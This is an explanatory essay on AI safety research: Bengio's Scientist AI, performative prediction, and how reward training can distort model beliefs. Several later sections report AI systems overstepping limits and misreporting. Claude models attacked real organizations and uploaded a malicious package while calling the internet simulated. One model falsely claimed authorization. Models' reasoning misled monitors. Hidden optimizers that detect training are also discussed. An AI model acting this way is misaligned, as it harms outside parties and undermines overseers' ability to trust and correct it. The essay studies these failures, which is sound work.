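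Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* argues that agentic predictors are an exponentially small fraction of possible predictors. But accurate predictors are also extremely rare, and training finds them because it rewards accuracy. The argument therefore depends on whether agency improves accuracy. If it does, agents could be common among the most accurate predictors even though they are rare overall. A single internal goal could also coordinate thousands of errors without any memory, because the same network answers every query.

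A hidden optimizer would have the lowest loss if it answered honestly in training and deviated only after release, which would require it to tell the two situations apart. LawZero's *Research* page describes an experiment in which language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had masked or added noise to some of the models' internal activity. Developers sometimes use this kind of masking during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use it as a sign that it is being trained. The experiment did not show any model using such a sign to deceive anyone.

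A predictor may cause harm even without a hidden optimizer. The LessWrong commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argued that persistent errors in a world model can work like persistent goals. For example, a predictor that always overrates the same drug would push thousands of doctors toward it. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, another response to the earlier design, predicts that the design will run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI.

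### Errors that barely affect the loss

The paper's appendix supports a small R_shell with a geometric argument. The predictor's errors can be represented as an arrow in a space with one direction for each query. Suppose there are a million directions, and the predictor is dangerous if at least 1 percent of the arrow's squared length lies in 100 directions that concern harm. An arrow pointing in a random direction has 0.01 percent there on average, and by the appendix's formula, its chance of reaching 1 percent is below 10^−7,800.

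This calculation assumes that the loss weights errors equally in every direction. In practice, some directions may be flat, meaning that the predictor's answers can change a lot while its loss barely changes. Suppose the loss gives errors on the 100 harm-related queries 10,000 times less weight than other errors. The squared errors on those queries can then be 10,000 times larger for the same loss. Their average share of the arrow's squared length rises from 0.01 percent to about 50 percent, so dangerous predictors are no longer rare.

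Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their argument can fail in this way. They therefore require training to give a minimum weight to queries about harm, including every query that the guardrail relies on. But the minimum applies to these queries as a group, so an individual query can still get very little weight, and the group may be too large for training to sample evenly. The designers must also know which harm to prevent before they can choose the queries.

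### A prior that takes sides

The posterior also depends on the prior. If two explanations fit all the past data equally well but make different predictions about next year, the prior alone determines their relative weights. If each extra bit in a program's length halves its prior probability, an explanation that is ten bits shorter gets 1,024 times as much weight. The lengths depend on the programming language used to write the explanations, so the choice of language can affect the predictions.

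The definition of consequence-invariance has the same problem. In the random walk, it ruled out steering toward 5 because the prior treated left and right alike. If the prior had assigned probability 1 to the deployed predictor steering toward 5, a predictor that did so would match the posterior and pass the test. Bengio and colleagues point out that any definition the posterior always satisfies must depend on the prior in this way.

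They also consider the case where the posterior comes to favour an explanation involving a malicious agent. They expect the predictor to report this explanation when asked and to give the agent's harmful acts a high probability, which would lead the guardrail to withhold more answers. This works if the explanation predicts the harm. But the theorem measures danger with the posterior's own probabilities, so if the posterior underestimates a hazard, an unsafe predictor may count as safe under the theorem. The safety argument therefore excludes priors and datasets chosen to produce harmful predictions.

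### Beliefs that cannot be put into words

A network might also contain information that does not appear in its output. For example, a predictor might contain a pattern that indicates a bridge will fail, even though its English explanations never describe the pattern. Researchers call the problem of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge".

Scientist AI is meant to reduce this problem by expressing its unobserved variables in ordinary language. Users can ask directly whether a hidden fact is true, and a component called the Explainer gives the assumptions behind an answer. Training also penalizes explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent. According to Bengio, the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie.

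Bengio and colleagues admit that some internal beliefs could still have no verbal form. They argue that safety does not require finding all of them, because a hidden belief can cause harm only by changing the predictor's answers, and the bound covers dangerous patterns of answers whatever their cause. This is a good reason not to make safety depend on reading every belief in the network, but safety then depends more on R_shell, because people could not rely on the predictor's explanations to reveal a dangerous pattern.

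### What has been built and tested

The July 2026 paper contains no experiment with a trained Scientist AI predictor. It states what contextualization has to achieve but does not provide a finished algorithm. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

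None of the three papers on LawZero's research page in late November 2026 included a test of the full design either, although the list was incomplete. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published that month, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

The theorem would not apply to the easiest system to build. In the 80,000 Hours interview, given before the paper appeared, Bengio said the guarantees require training from scratch. Fine-tuning an existing language model would be cheaper, but the model would start with whatever goals it had already acquired. He expected the first version to be a "scrappy" system that probably wouldn't meet all the conditions, but thought it could still be useful as a guardrail.

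LawZero also wants to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size. This would test whether contextualization works and whether it makes models much less capable. It would be a weaker test for hidden optimizers, because a small model may not be capable enough to develop one.

*AI Safety* (2026), which supports the Scientist AI design, recommends combining the predictor with other controls that are at least partly independent of it. Such controls would reduce the damage if one of the untested premises were false.

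## What happens when a prediction changes what it predicts?

A newspaper's forecast of a bank run, unlike a weather forecast, may cause what it predicts, because readers who believe it will withdraw their money. Proper scoring rules reward honesty only when forecasts don't affect the outcome. Training on past data, as in the Scientist AI design, doesn't remove the problem, because people will still read the predictor's answers and act on them.

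Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, called a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, mention school districts that predict which students will fail to graduate and then give those students extra help.

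### Why an answer becomes an action

In ordinary training, the data stay the same while the model changes. Perdomo and colleagues instead give each model θ its own distribution of outcomes, D(θ), which describes what happens once people use that model. The quantity to minimize is then

Performative risk(θ) = the expected loss of θ on outcomes drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, a model can lower the loss either by matching the outcomes better or by bringing about outcomes that are easier to match. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this problem is a special case of the decision problems studied in reinforcement learning, with the released model as the action and its loss in place of a reward.

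Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. In a simplified version, the probability of heads is 0.7 + 0.2 × (p − 0.5), where p is the published forecast. A forecast of 0.7 raises the probability to 0.74. If the developers update the forecast to 0.74, the probability becomes 0.748, and further updates bring both numbers to 0.75, where they stay.

But a forecast of 0.83 scores better than 0.75. Its expected squared penalty is about 0.183, compared with 0.1875, even though the true probability is then only 0.77. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the penalty by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

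### Honest forecasts of different worlds

A fixed point is a forecast that is accurate once published. In symbols, f(p) = p, where f(p) is the probability of the event after someone publishes the forecast p. The coin has one fixed point, but some other events have several.

Suppose that a forecast of 0.1 for a fuel shortage would come true, and so would a forecast of 0.5, because more drivers would fill their tanks early. Under the quadratic (Brier) score, a forecast p that comes true has an expected penalty of

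p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

The expected squared error is 0.09 for a forecast of 0.1 and 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5. Both forecasts are honest, but a process that selects predictors by their accuracy after publication will favour a predictor that announces 0.1.

In this case, the more predictable world is also the better one, but only by coincidence. A self-fulfilling forecast of 0.9 would also have a penalty of 0.09.

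Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which the probability of a bank run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The table shows what happens after four possible forecasts.

| Published forecast | Resulting probability of a run | Expected squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
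| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The first three forecasts are fixed points. The score does not distinguish between a bank that will probably survive and one that will probably fail. The best-scoring forecast is a false claim that the run is certain, which makes the run nearly certain.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule. Under mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. For questions with two outcomes, but not for those with three or more, a specially designed rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired. However, accuracy then matters exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, which makes the rule impractical.

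### The Parable of Predict-O-Matic

A predictor may arrive at a self-fulfilling prophecy even if no part of it searches for one. Abram Demski illustrates this in a 2019 short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a company that builds a general prediction machine. An employee worries that the machine will make self-fulfilling prophecies, although its training only reduces prediction error. A mathematician explains that repeated training might settle on such a prophecy, but might also cycle or drift indefinitely. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where a trader who has bet on an event can profit by causing it.

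The mechanism is a feedback loop in which people act on a forecast, their actions change the data, and the next round of training fits the new data. If the loop settles, it settles on forecasts that match outcomes. A predictor that can anticipate the loop may make such a forecast from the start. Parts of a predictor could also gain influence in the way the economist describes, if training strengthens them whenever their forecasts come true.

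Whether the loop leads to honest forecasts depends on the training. Oesterheld and colleagues consider methods that hold the outcome probabilities fixed while adjusting the forecast, then update the probabilities and repeat. Under suitable conditions, these methods lead to fixed points without favouring the more predictable ones. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that suitably regularized retraining can settle even when the model has a very strong influence on the data, provided the data contain a stable signal.

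However, the starting point then determines which fixed point the process reaches. In the bank example, retraining from a forecast of 0.5 leads to 0.1, while retraining from 0.7 leads to 0.9. The bank's survival may therefore depend on how someone initialized the model, even though the training isn't aimed at either outcome.

The incentive to manipulate can also arise without feedback from published answers. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several ways this can happen, including when a model has learned to search for high-scoring predictions and when competition between developers rewards accurate models. Consequence-invariant training rules out selecting a predictor for the effects of its answers, but someone must still decide which answers to publish.

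### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle" that can earn a reward only when nobody sees its answer. With a small probability, the system hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. Otherwise, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before people read its answer.

The oracle maximizes its expected reward by reporting what would happen if nobody read the answer. It gains nothing from a manipulative answer, because answers that people read never earn a reward. The design requires an automatic scoring system that the oracle cannot tamper with.

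Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing this forecast raised the profit to 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

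The gap matters less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. A town can use an estimate of how many people a flood will kill if nobody hears the forecast. For other questions, Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that the answer describes the wrong world, because anyone who asks already knows that she will read it.

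The design also makes the oracle hard to train. If the system hides one answer in a thousand, the oracle learns only from that one. To learn whether a medical treatment works, researchers must test it even when nobody has seen the oracle's answer. They also can't ask a second oracle a question whose answer was hidden, because the first might predict the effects of the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* offers a variant that hides answers only in the system's planning model, so nobody has to hide real answers.

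### Predicting the effect of publication

Bengio and colleagues take readers' reactions into account. They want the Scientist AI predictor to answer questions of the form

Q(y | x, do(published forecast = q))

or how likely y is if the system publishes q. Because publication is an intervention, the published number can change the predictor's view of the future but not of the past. Each such question has a single correct answer under the posterior, even when several forecasts would come true.

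The scaffold, the program around the predictor, can then try different values of q and look for those that the predictor would still endorse after publication:

q = Q(y | x, do(published forecast = q))

In the bank example, it would find 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Bengio and colleagues say the scaffold should choose among such forecasts by "explicit, audited criteria", including which is safer. People can then inspect the program that makes the choice.

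This method depends on how well the predictor can predict people's reactions to forecasts nobody has published before. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating simple situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It is unclear how well what the predictor learns from these situations would apply to something like a national banking panic.

Some questions also have no fixed point. In an example from Hudson, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. Some patients have a 90 percent risk without extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. For them, a forecast of 90 percent is too high because it triggers the extra care, and a forecast of 20 percent is too low because it doesn't.

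When there is no fixed point, Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to choose the forecast that comes closest to satisfying the equation. In the hospital example, that forecast is exactly 70 percent, which is 20 points too low, whereas any forecast above the threshold would be at least 50 points too high. With a forecast of 70 percent, however, the patient gets no extra care and has a 90 percent chance of dying. The rule is therefore dangerous here unless a separate check on predicted harm blocks the answer.

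### Making predictors compete

The doctors would do better with two forecasts, one for each treatment. But a single predictor scored on accuracy can get a better score by misreporting one of them. If it correctly reports a 20 percent risk with extra care and a 90 percent risk without it, the doctors give the extra care, and the predictor's expected squared penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it falsely reports that extra care would raise the risk to 95 percent, the doctors withhold the care. The expected penalty is then only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, because the 90 percent forecast is scored and the false one is never tested.

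Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this problem is general. If a decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can make a single predictor reliably honest. A rule that could would have to depend on the decision-maker's preferences, which are hard to specify.

Hudson avoids this result by using at least two predictors and scoring each one relative to the others:

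Score of a predictor = its own accuracy score − the average accuracy score of the others

Suppose two predictors both know the true risks. If they tell the same lie and the doctors withhold care, they get the same penalty, so neither wins. If only one lies, the doctors believe the more favourable forecast for each treatment and give the extra care. The liar's penalty is then about 0.72 and the honest predictor's is 0.16, so the honest one wins.

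Hudson's main theorem covers two or more predictors that know the true probabilities. If the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action and then takes the best action, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no predictor can gain by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, she takes the action she would have chosen if she had known the true probabilities. A second theorem shows that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only rules of this competitive form can work for every set of preferences.

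Hudson also trained neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded ordinary predictors for influencing the choice of action. These predictors became more accurate about the actions taken but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With competitive scoring, overall accuracy and the decision-maker's results continued to improve. In a second experiment, competition between two slightly different predictions from the same network eliminated learned manipulation faster than removing the reward for it. These experiments show that competitive scoring can work in a simple setting, but they don't show how often ordinary training produces manipulation.

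The theorem assumes that every predictor knows the truth, which is unrealistic, although the two competing predictions in the experiments sometimes differed. Competition also gives predictors only a weak incentive to be honest about actions the decision-maker does not take. Hudson can strengthen this incentive by having the decision-maker choose at random among actions she finds acceptable.

The decision-maker must also describe the actions in detail. In Hudson's example, if a diner asks only about restaurants, the predictor can still influence what she orders. The method works best when a forecast affects the world through one person's decision. A bank run results from the decisions of thousands of readers, so the newspaper can't ask for a forecast for each of its own options and pick the best outcome unless it treats publication itself as the action.

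### A rule for choosing among fixed points

Heitzig argues that the danger comes from letting the predictor choose which forecast to give, not from its influence on the outcome. He imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. A forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would turn out to be accurate, because investors will read it too. A predictor that picks one of these makes a decision about her company based on something other than her question.

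His remedy is to report a set of probabilities according to a rule fixed in advance. If f(C) is the probability of the event after the predictor reports the set C, the rule asks for the smallest set that satisfies

C = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C }

If readers narrow the set down and act on any part of it, the resulting probability is still in the set, and the set contains only probabilities that can result this way. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists. If publication has no effect, that set contains only the ordinary forecast.

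For simple questions, he restricts the answer to an interval. Under a monotonicity assumption, the interval runs from the probability with no forecast to the fixed point that repeated questioning would reach. Suppose the bank in the earlier example would have a 0.3 probability of a run if nobody published a forecast. Publishing a forecast of 0.3 would lower the probability to about 0.25, and repeated updates would bring it down to 0.1, so the predictor would report "0.1 to 0.3". If the probability started at 0.7, the predictor would report "0.7 to 0.9".

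The rule leaves the predictor nothing to choose, but it may worsen the position of a bank already in trouble. Heitzig also proposes a more even-handed version, in which the predictor reports an interval that includes every single-number forecast that would come true. For the bank, this interval would have to run from 0.1 to 0.9, which would tell depositors very little. Training a predictor to report such intervals is also difficult, because proper scoring rules do not easily extend to them.

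Someone must still choose between the two versions, or decide to publish a single number or nothing at all. A central bank would probably publish 0.1 because it wants the bank to survive. That is a sensible reason, but it is a goal that can't be derived from any measure of accuracy. Choosing which self-fulfilling forecast to publish is therefore a decision about the world, whether a person or a machine makes it.

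## Does training a system to reach goals distort its beliefs?

An agent's goals can also influence its beliefs. Suppose a courier company trains a route planner on customer ratings and uses them to adjust the whole system, including its traffic estimates. Training may then change an estimate because the change improves the ratings, even if the estimate becomes no more accurate. The planner could fail to learn about anything that doesn't affect its ratings, or it could form false beliefs that improve them.

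### Learning only what affects the reward

A robot's world model could predict every pixel its camera will see, but most pixels are irrelevant to any task. Many engineers therefore use a latent model, which compresses what the robot has seen into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. Zhu points out that predicting these numbers accurately is not enough. A model that turned every scene into the number 7 would predict the next number perfectly, but that number would carry no information about the scene. Engineers can prevent this by also training the model to reconstruct the camera image or predict rewards.

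DeepMind's MuZero used rewards to learn Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. Its model predicts the reward, the best move and the value of a position, which is the total reward to expect from there. Its training does not require the model to reproduce the board.

Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gives the same expected rewards as the real environment. In a simple version, the condition is

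r̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

for every state s, every action a and every value function v in a chosen set. Here r is the immediate reward, P gives the probability of each next state s′, γ discounts later rewards, and the hats mark the model's versions.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns one point per delivered box and can use either of two equally fast corridors, one of which has wet paint on the floor. A model that treats the corridors as identical satisfies the equation and will plan deliveries perfectly, but it can't predict which route will leave tracks in the paint.

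This is a serious loss, because a mild agent needs to foresee such side effects. Training on more varied tasks would help, since each new task makes more of the world relevant, but a side effect that no task penalizes would still be missing from the agent's beliefs.

### How joint training can produce optimism

Some robots use a world-action model, which predicts both what will happen and what the robot should do. Zhu argues for training the two together because predicting images gives the network much more to learn from. An action for a robot arm may consist of seven numbers, while a camera image contains hundreds of thousands. One such system, Fast-WAM, chose actions about as well as its competitors without generating any future images when it ran, apparently because learning to predict had already improved its choice of actions.

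Training a model to act as well as predict could distort its predictions. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, warn that joint training may lead a model to predict overly optimistic states, which its policy can then exploit. They do not report a measurement of this effect.

A small example shows how it could happen. A planner predicts that a trip over a bridge will take w minutes, and the data show an average of 30. Engineers train w on a single loss that adds the squared prediction error to a penalty of 10 points for each minute the planner expects to spend:

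Loss(w) = (w − 30)² + 10w

A prediction of 25 minimizes the loss at 275, while an accurate prediction of 30 has a loss of 300. Training therefore makes the planner predict that the bridge is five minutes faster than it is. This optimism increases when the planner has less data. If it had less data about the bridge, so that accuracy counted half as much, the prediction would fall to 20.

Rewarding only real trips would remove the incentive to imagine fast ones, but rewards for real trips can also bias beliefs. Suppose a car brakes whenever it predicts a probability above 0.5 that a pedestrian will step into the road. If a collision is nine times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake at any probability above 0.1. If training can adjust the predictions but not the threshold, it will push predictions just above 0.1 up past 0.5. The car then drives more safely, but its predictions are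 too high for any other use. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would produce the same driving and keep the predictions accurate.

### Stop-gradients

Lu and colleagues describe the alternative of separate training signals for the world model and the policy. When both parts belong to one network, a device called a stop-gradient can keep the reward from changing the predictions. It works as follows:

1. The network turns an observation into an internal representation. One branch uses this representation to predict what will happen, and another uses it to choose an action.
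2. The training program computes a prediction loss for the first branch and a policy loss for the second.
3. Working backward from each loss, the program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that loss. These quantities are the gradients, and the program uses them to adjust the weights.
4. At the point where the policy branch reads the representation, the stop-gradient replaces the policy's signal with zero. The policy loss can still adjust the policy branch, but not the weights that produce the representation.

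In the bridge example, the full gradient for w is 2(w − 30) + 10, which is zero at w = 25. With a stop-gradient, the planner treats w as a fixed number when it calculates the penalty. Only 2(w − 30) remains, so the prediction settles at 30.

Some agents improve their actions by calculating how a different action would change the predicted reward, so the policy's training signal has to pass through the world model. Engineers can let the signal through but freeze the world model's weights while the policy learns. Lu and colleagues mention a related use of freezing, to preserve what a video model has learned while engineers adapt it to control a robot.

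Neither method isolates beliefs completely. The policy still determines which situations the agent encounters, and so which data its world model learns from. Engineers may also keep whichever version of the model earned the most reward, which selects beliefs by the reward they lead to, even without any gradient. A policy can also exploit errors in a model that it can't change.

Training the two parts separately also has drawbacks. Lu and colleagues note that a model trained only to predict may produce realistic futures that are of little use for control, and that coordinating the parts remains difficult.

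### Overconfidence and flattery in language models

A stop-gradient is harder to place in a language model that reasons in words, because the words that express its beliefs are also actions that reinforcement learning can make more or less likely.

An early sign that training a system to reach goals may distort its beliefs was a loss of calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on exam questions before human-feedback training and noticeably less so afterwards.

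Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Binary Rewards* how a simple reward can have this effect. If a model gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knows, and there is no penalty for being confident when wrong. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters this way on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on other kinds of questions. On the kind used in training, the error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, probably because the model stayed very confident while its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent.

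Another early sign was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) lists it among the habits that models acquire by accident when the reward is imperfect. If users approve of 70 percent of the answers that agree with them and 50 percent of those that correct them, training on approval will favour agreement even when the user is wrong.

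A model can give a sycophantic answer without its beliefs having changed. It may agree with a user who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but still answer "Canberra" when the user expresses no opinion. In that case, training has distorted the model's reports, and a more neutral question can recover its beliefs.

### Arguing for a trained conclusion

Reward can also affect the reasoning that leads to an answer. Howe and Carroll studied motivated reasoning, in which someone starts with a desired conclusion and looks for arguments to support it. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to write out its reasoning before answering. In one setting, the reward favoured complying with harmful requests. In four others, it favoured safe options, risky options, immediate payoffs and delayed payoffs, respectively.

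The researchers then gave each model a set of principles that called for the opposite behavior and tested it on about 60 new questions. Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the principles less and less, and a larger model, used as a judge, rated their reasoning as increasingly motivated. One model produced the argument that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would lead people to fight racism. The same trend appeared whether the reward had favored caution or risk. To check the judge, one of the researchers rated 50 responses by hand, and 46 ratings were within one point of the judge's on a five-point scale.

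This kind of reasoning can mislead a monitor. Howe and Carroll asked an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B whether each answer followed the principles. As training progressed, the reasoning more often led the monitor to approve violations that it caught when it saw only the answer. A more capable monitor made this mistake in at most 2 of 60 cases.

The study has several limitations. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, and every training example rewarded the unwanted behavior, which is unlikely in practice. In the four settings about choices, the main version of the test also asked for the model's preferred answer before it considered the principles, which encourages rationalization. Without that step, the trend usually remained but was less smooth. Finally, whether to take money now or later is largely a matter of preference. The experiments show that reward can distort a model's arguments,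 but they provide less evidence about its factual beliefs.

### Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

A series of incidents in 2026 did involve a matter of fact, namely whether the targets of an attack were real. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during hacking exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first concluded that the models had attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described a fourth incident and revised this explanation, judging that the models' reasoning had been biased.

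In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as simulated. For example, when security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79 percent of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified only about 1 percent as real.

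This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. The copies answered a direct question, while the original model often didn't address the issue. The original's instructions also implied a simulation, so it had a legitimate reason to expect one. Anthropic's analysis of a second incident partly avoids the first problem because it covers only a period when the model was actively investigating whether the internet was real. Copies of that model judged 66 percent of the evidence to be real, compared with 31 percent in the original reasoning.

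Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems, even as it saw much more evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic replayed the incident up to various points and asked the model about this possibility. Soon after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88 percent of its answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was near zero.

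The failure lay partly in how the model chose its actions, so correcting its belief might not have been enough. In another test, Anthropic added realistic details, such as genuine security certificates, just before the model committed to its plan. The model then said that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time either way. It reliably abandoned its original plan only when told outright in a message that the host was on the public internet.

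In a third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise authorized the attack. When questioned, it claimed to have authorization in 75 percent of cases, but it always withdrew the claim when asked who had granted it. This mistake about permission also allowed the task to continue.

These findings show that a model can interpret evidence differently when it is pursuing a task, but they don't show that training on rewards caused the difference. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, so the models may have learned to expect a simulation. A tendency to continue an earlier course of action also seems to contribute. A reminder to attack only the named targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays if it came right before the next action, but in only 40 percent if it came three turns earlier.

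Anthropic found no single root cause of biased reasoning. The share of Mythos 5's training episodes with mild forms of it fell from 3.4 to 2.0 percent during reinforcement learning, when it should have risen if reward steadily distorted beliefs. Two newer models also scored better than Mythos 5 on a separate test.

It is also unclear what Mythos 5 believed. Anthropic used a tool that translates a network's internal activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning mentioned a simulation, the tool's descriptions suggested that the environment was real. If these were accurate, the network still held information that contradicted its reasoning. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers this evidence weak.

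As in Howe and Carroll's experiment, the model's reasoning misled a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50 percent when it couldn't. But hiding the reasoning would not always help, because the same system would probably have missed another of the incidents if the model had not described the harm it caused.

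### When a separate score protects beliefs

An optimist could argue that beliefs and goals can safely share a network as long as the beliefs get their own score. Damani and colleagues tested a reward of this kind. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

Reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the best report is q = p, as with the squared penalty for rain forecasts. The expected reward is then p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

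Some strictly proper scoring rules would fail here. With the logarithmic score, a model that gives an answer with a 0.6 chance of being correct, and honestly reports that confidence, would have an expected reward of about −0.07. It could get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it.

The table shows the results for the training questions and the average for six other question sets. The separate judge is a second model of the same size that estimates whether the first model's answers are correct.

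| Method | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

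The model that both answered and judged its answers was slightly better calibrated than the separate judge. Damani and colleagues suggest that it may benefit from using the same internal representations for both tasks. Calibration depended much more on the reward than on the instructions. Just asking the model trained on correctness to analyze its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on the trained task only from 0.37 to 0.34.

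But in this reward, the stated confidence affects only its own score. Suppose users also prefer confident answers, which adds 0.5q to the reward. The best report is then p + 0.25, so a model with a 0.6 chance of being correct should claim 0.85. The reward still includes the calibration score, but it no longer produces honest reports. The same problem occurred in the bridge example, where the prediction had its own accuracy term but was still five minutes too low.

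An agent's beliefs about its situation usually affect its reward in other ways. If a model concludes that its target is real, it should stop, but then it loses the reward for completing the task. Developers could score such beliefs directly, but only in training exercises where the truth varies and they know what it is. They also couldn't assume that good calibration would carry over to new situations, given the remaining error of 0.21 on other tasks.

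Developers can also change what the task rewards. Anthropic built training environments with impossible tasks, in which a model earns a reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle, so rationalizing a workaround is less likely to be rewarded. Anthropic left early versions of these environments out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazier, and now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with more of these environments. That version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

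## Does searching for good hypotheses require goal-directed thinking?

Bayes' rule is the correct way to reweigh hypotheses when evidence arrives, but it doesn't supply them. A predictor has to find them first, and there are usually too many to list. Suppose a doctor wants to know how several symptoms and conditions influence one another. She can draw each possible answer as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If loops are not allowed, there are 25 possible diagrams for three symptoms or conditions and about 4.2 × 10^18 for ten.

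*Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) points out that provable statements are a tiny subset of all mathematical statements, so guessing at random will not produce interesting theorems. A useful search has to concentrate on the promising parts of the space. If only a goal-directed agent can do that well, then an agent that forms strong beliefs will also pursue goals strongly.

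### Choices inside a computation

In 2011, Holden Karnofsky introduced the idea of a "tool AI", which calculates and displays answers but leaves people to act on them. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to the driver. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such tools will be less intelligent than agents, because thinking well also involves choosing actions.

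Some of these actions happen while a network computes an answer, such as focusing on certain parts of the input or deciding how long to keep computing. Others happen during training, such as picking which examples to learn from and how far to adjust the network after each one. Still others involve designing the network or collecting new data. Gwern argues that at each level, a system that learns to choose well can beat one that follows fixed rules. In one simple problem, reducing the error to ε takes on the order of 1/ε randomly chosen examples but only log(1/ε) well-chosen ones. For an error of 0.001, that is roughly 1,000 examples versus 10.

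Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent that does nothing except answer questions is a tool, so the best agent can't do worse than the best tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Gwern grants that someone could accept the proof and still think agents and tools are equally intelligent.

The proof also doesn't show that the extra choices must serve a goal in the outside world. A language model's attention mechanism selects which earlier words to use, but ordinary text-prediction training adjusts it only to reduce prediction error. Developers can score most of the choices on Gwern's list the same way, against a fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues allow such learned choices in Scientist AI. If a component learns to select tools, such as a database search, they want to judge it by whether it lowers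 the predictor's loss, not by what it achieves in the world.

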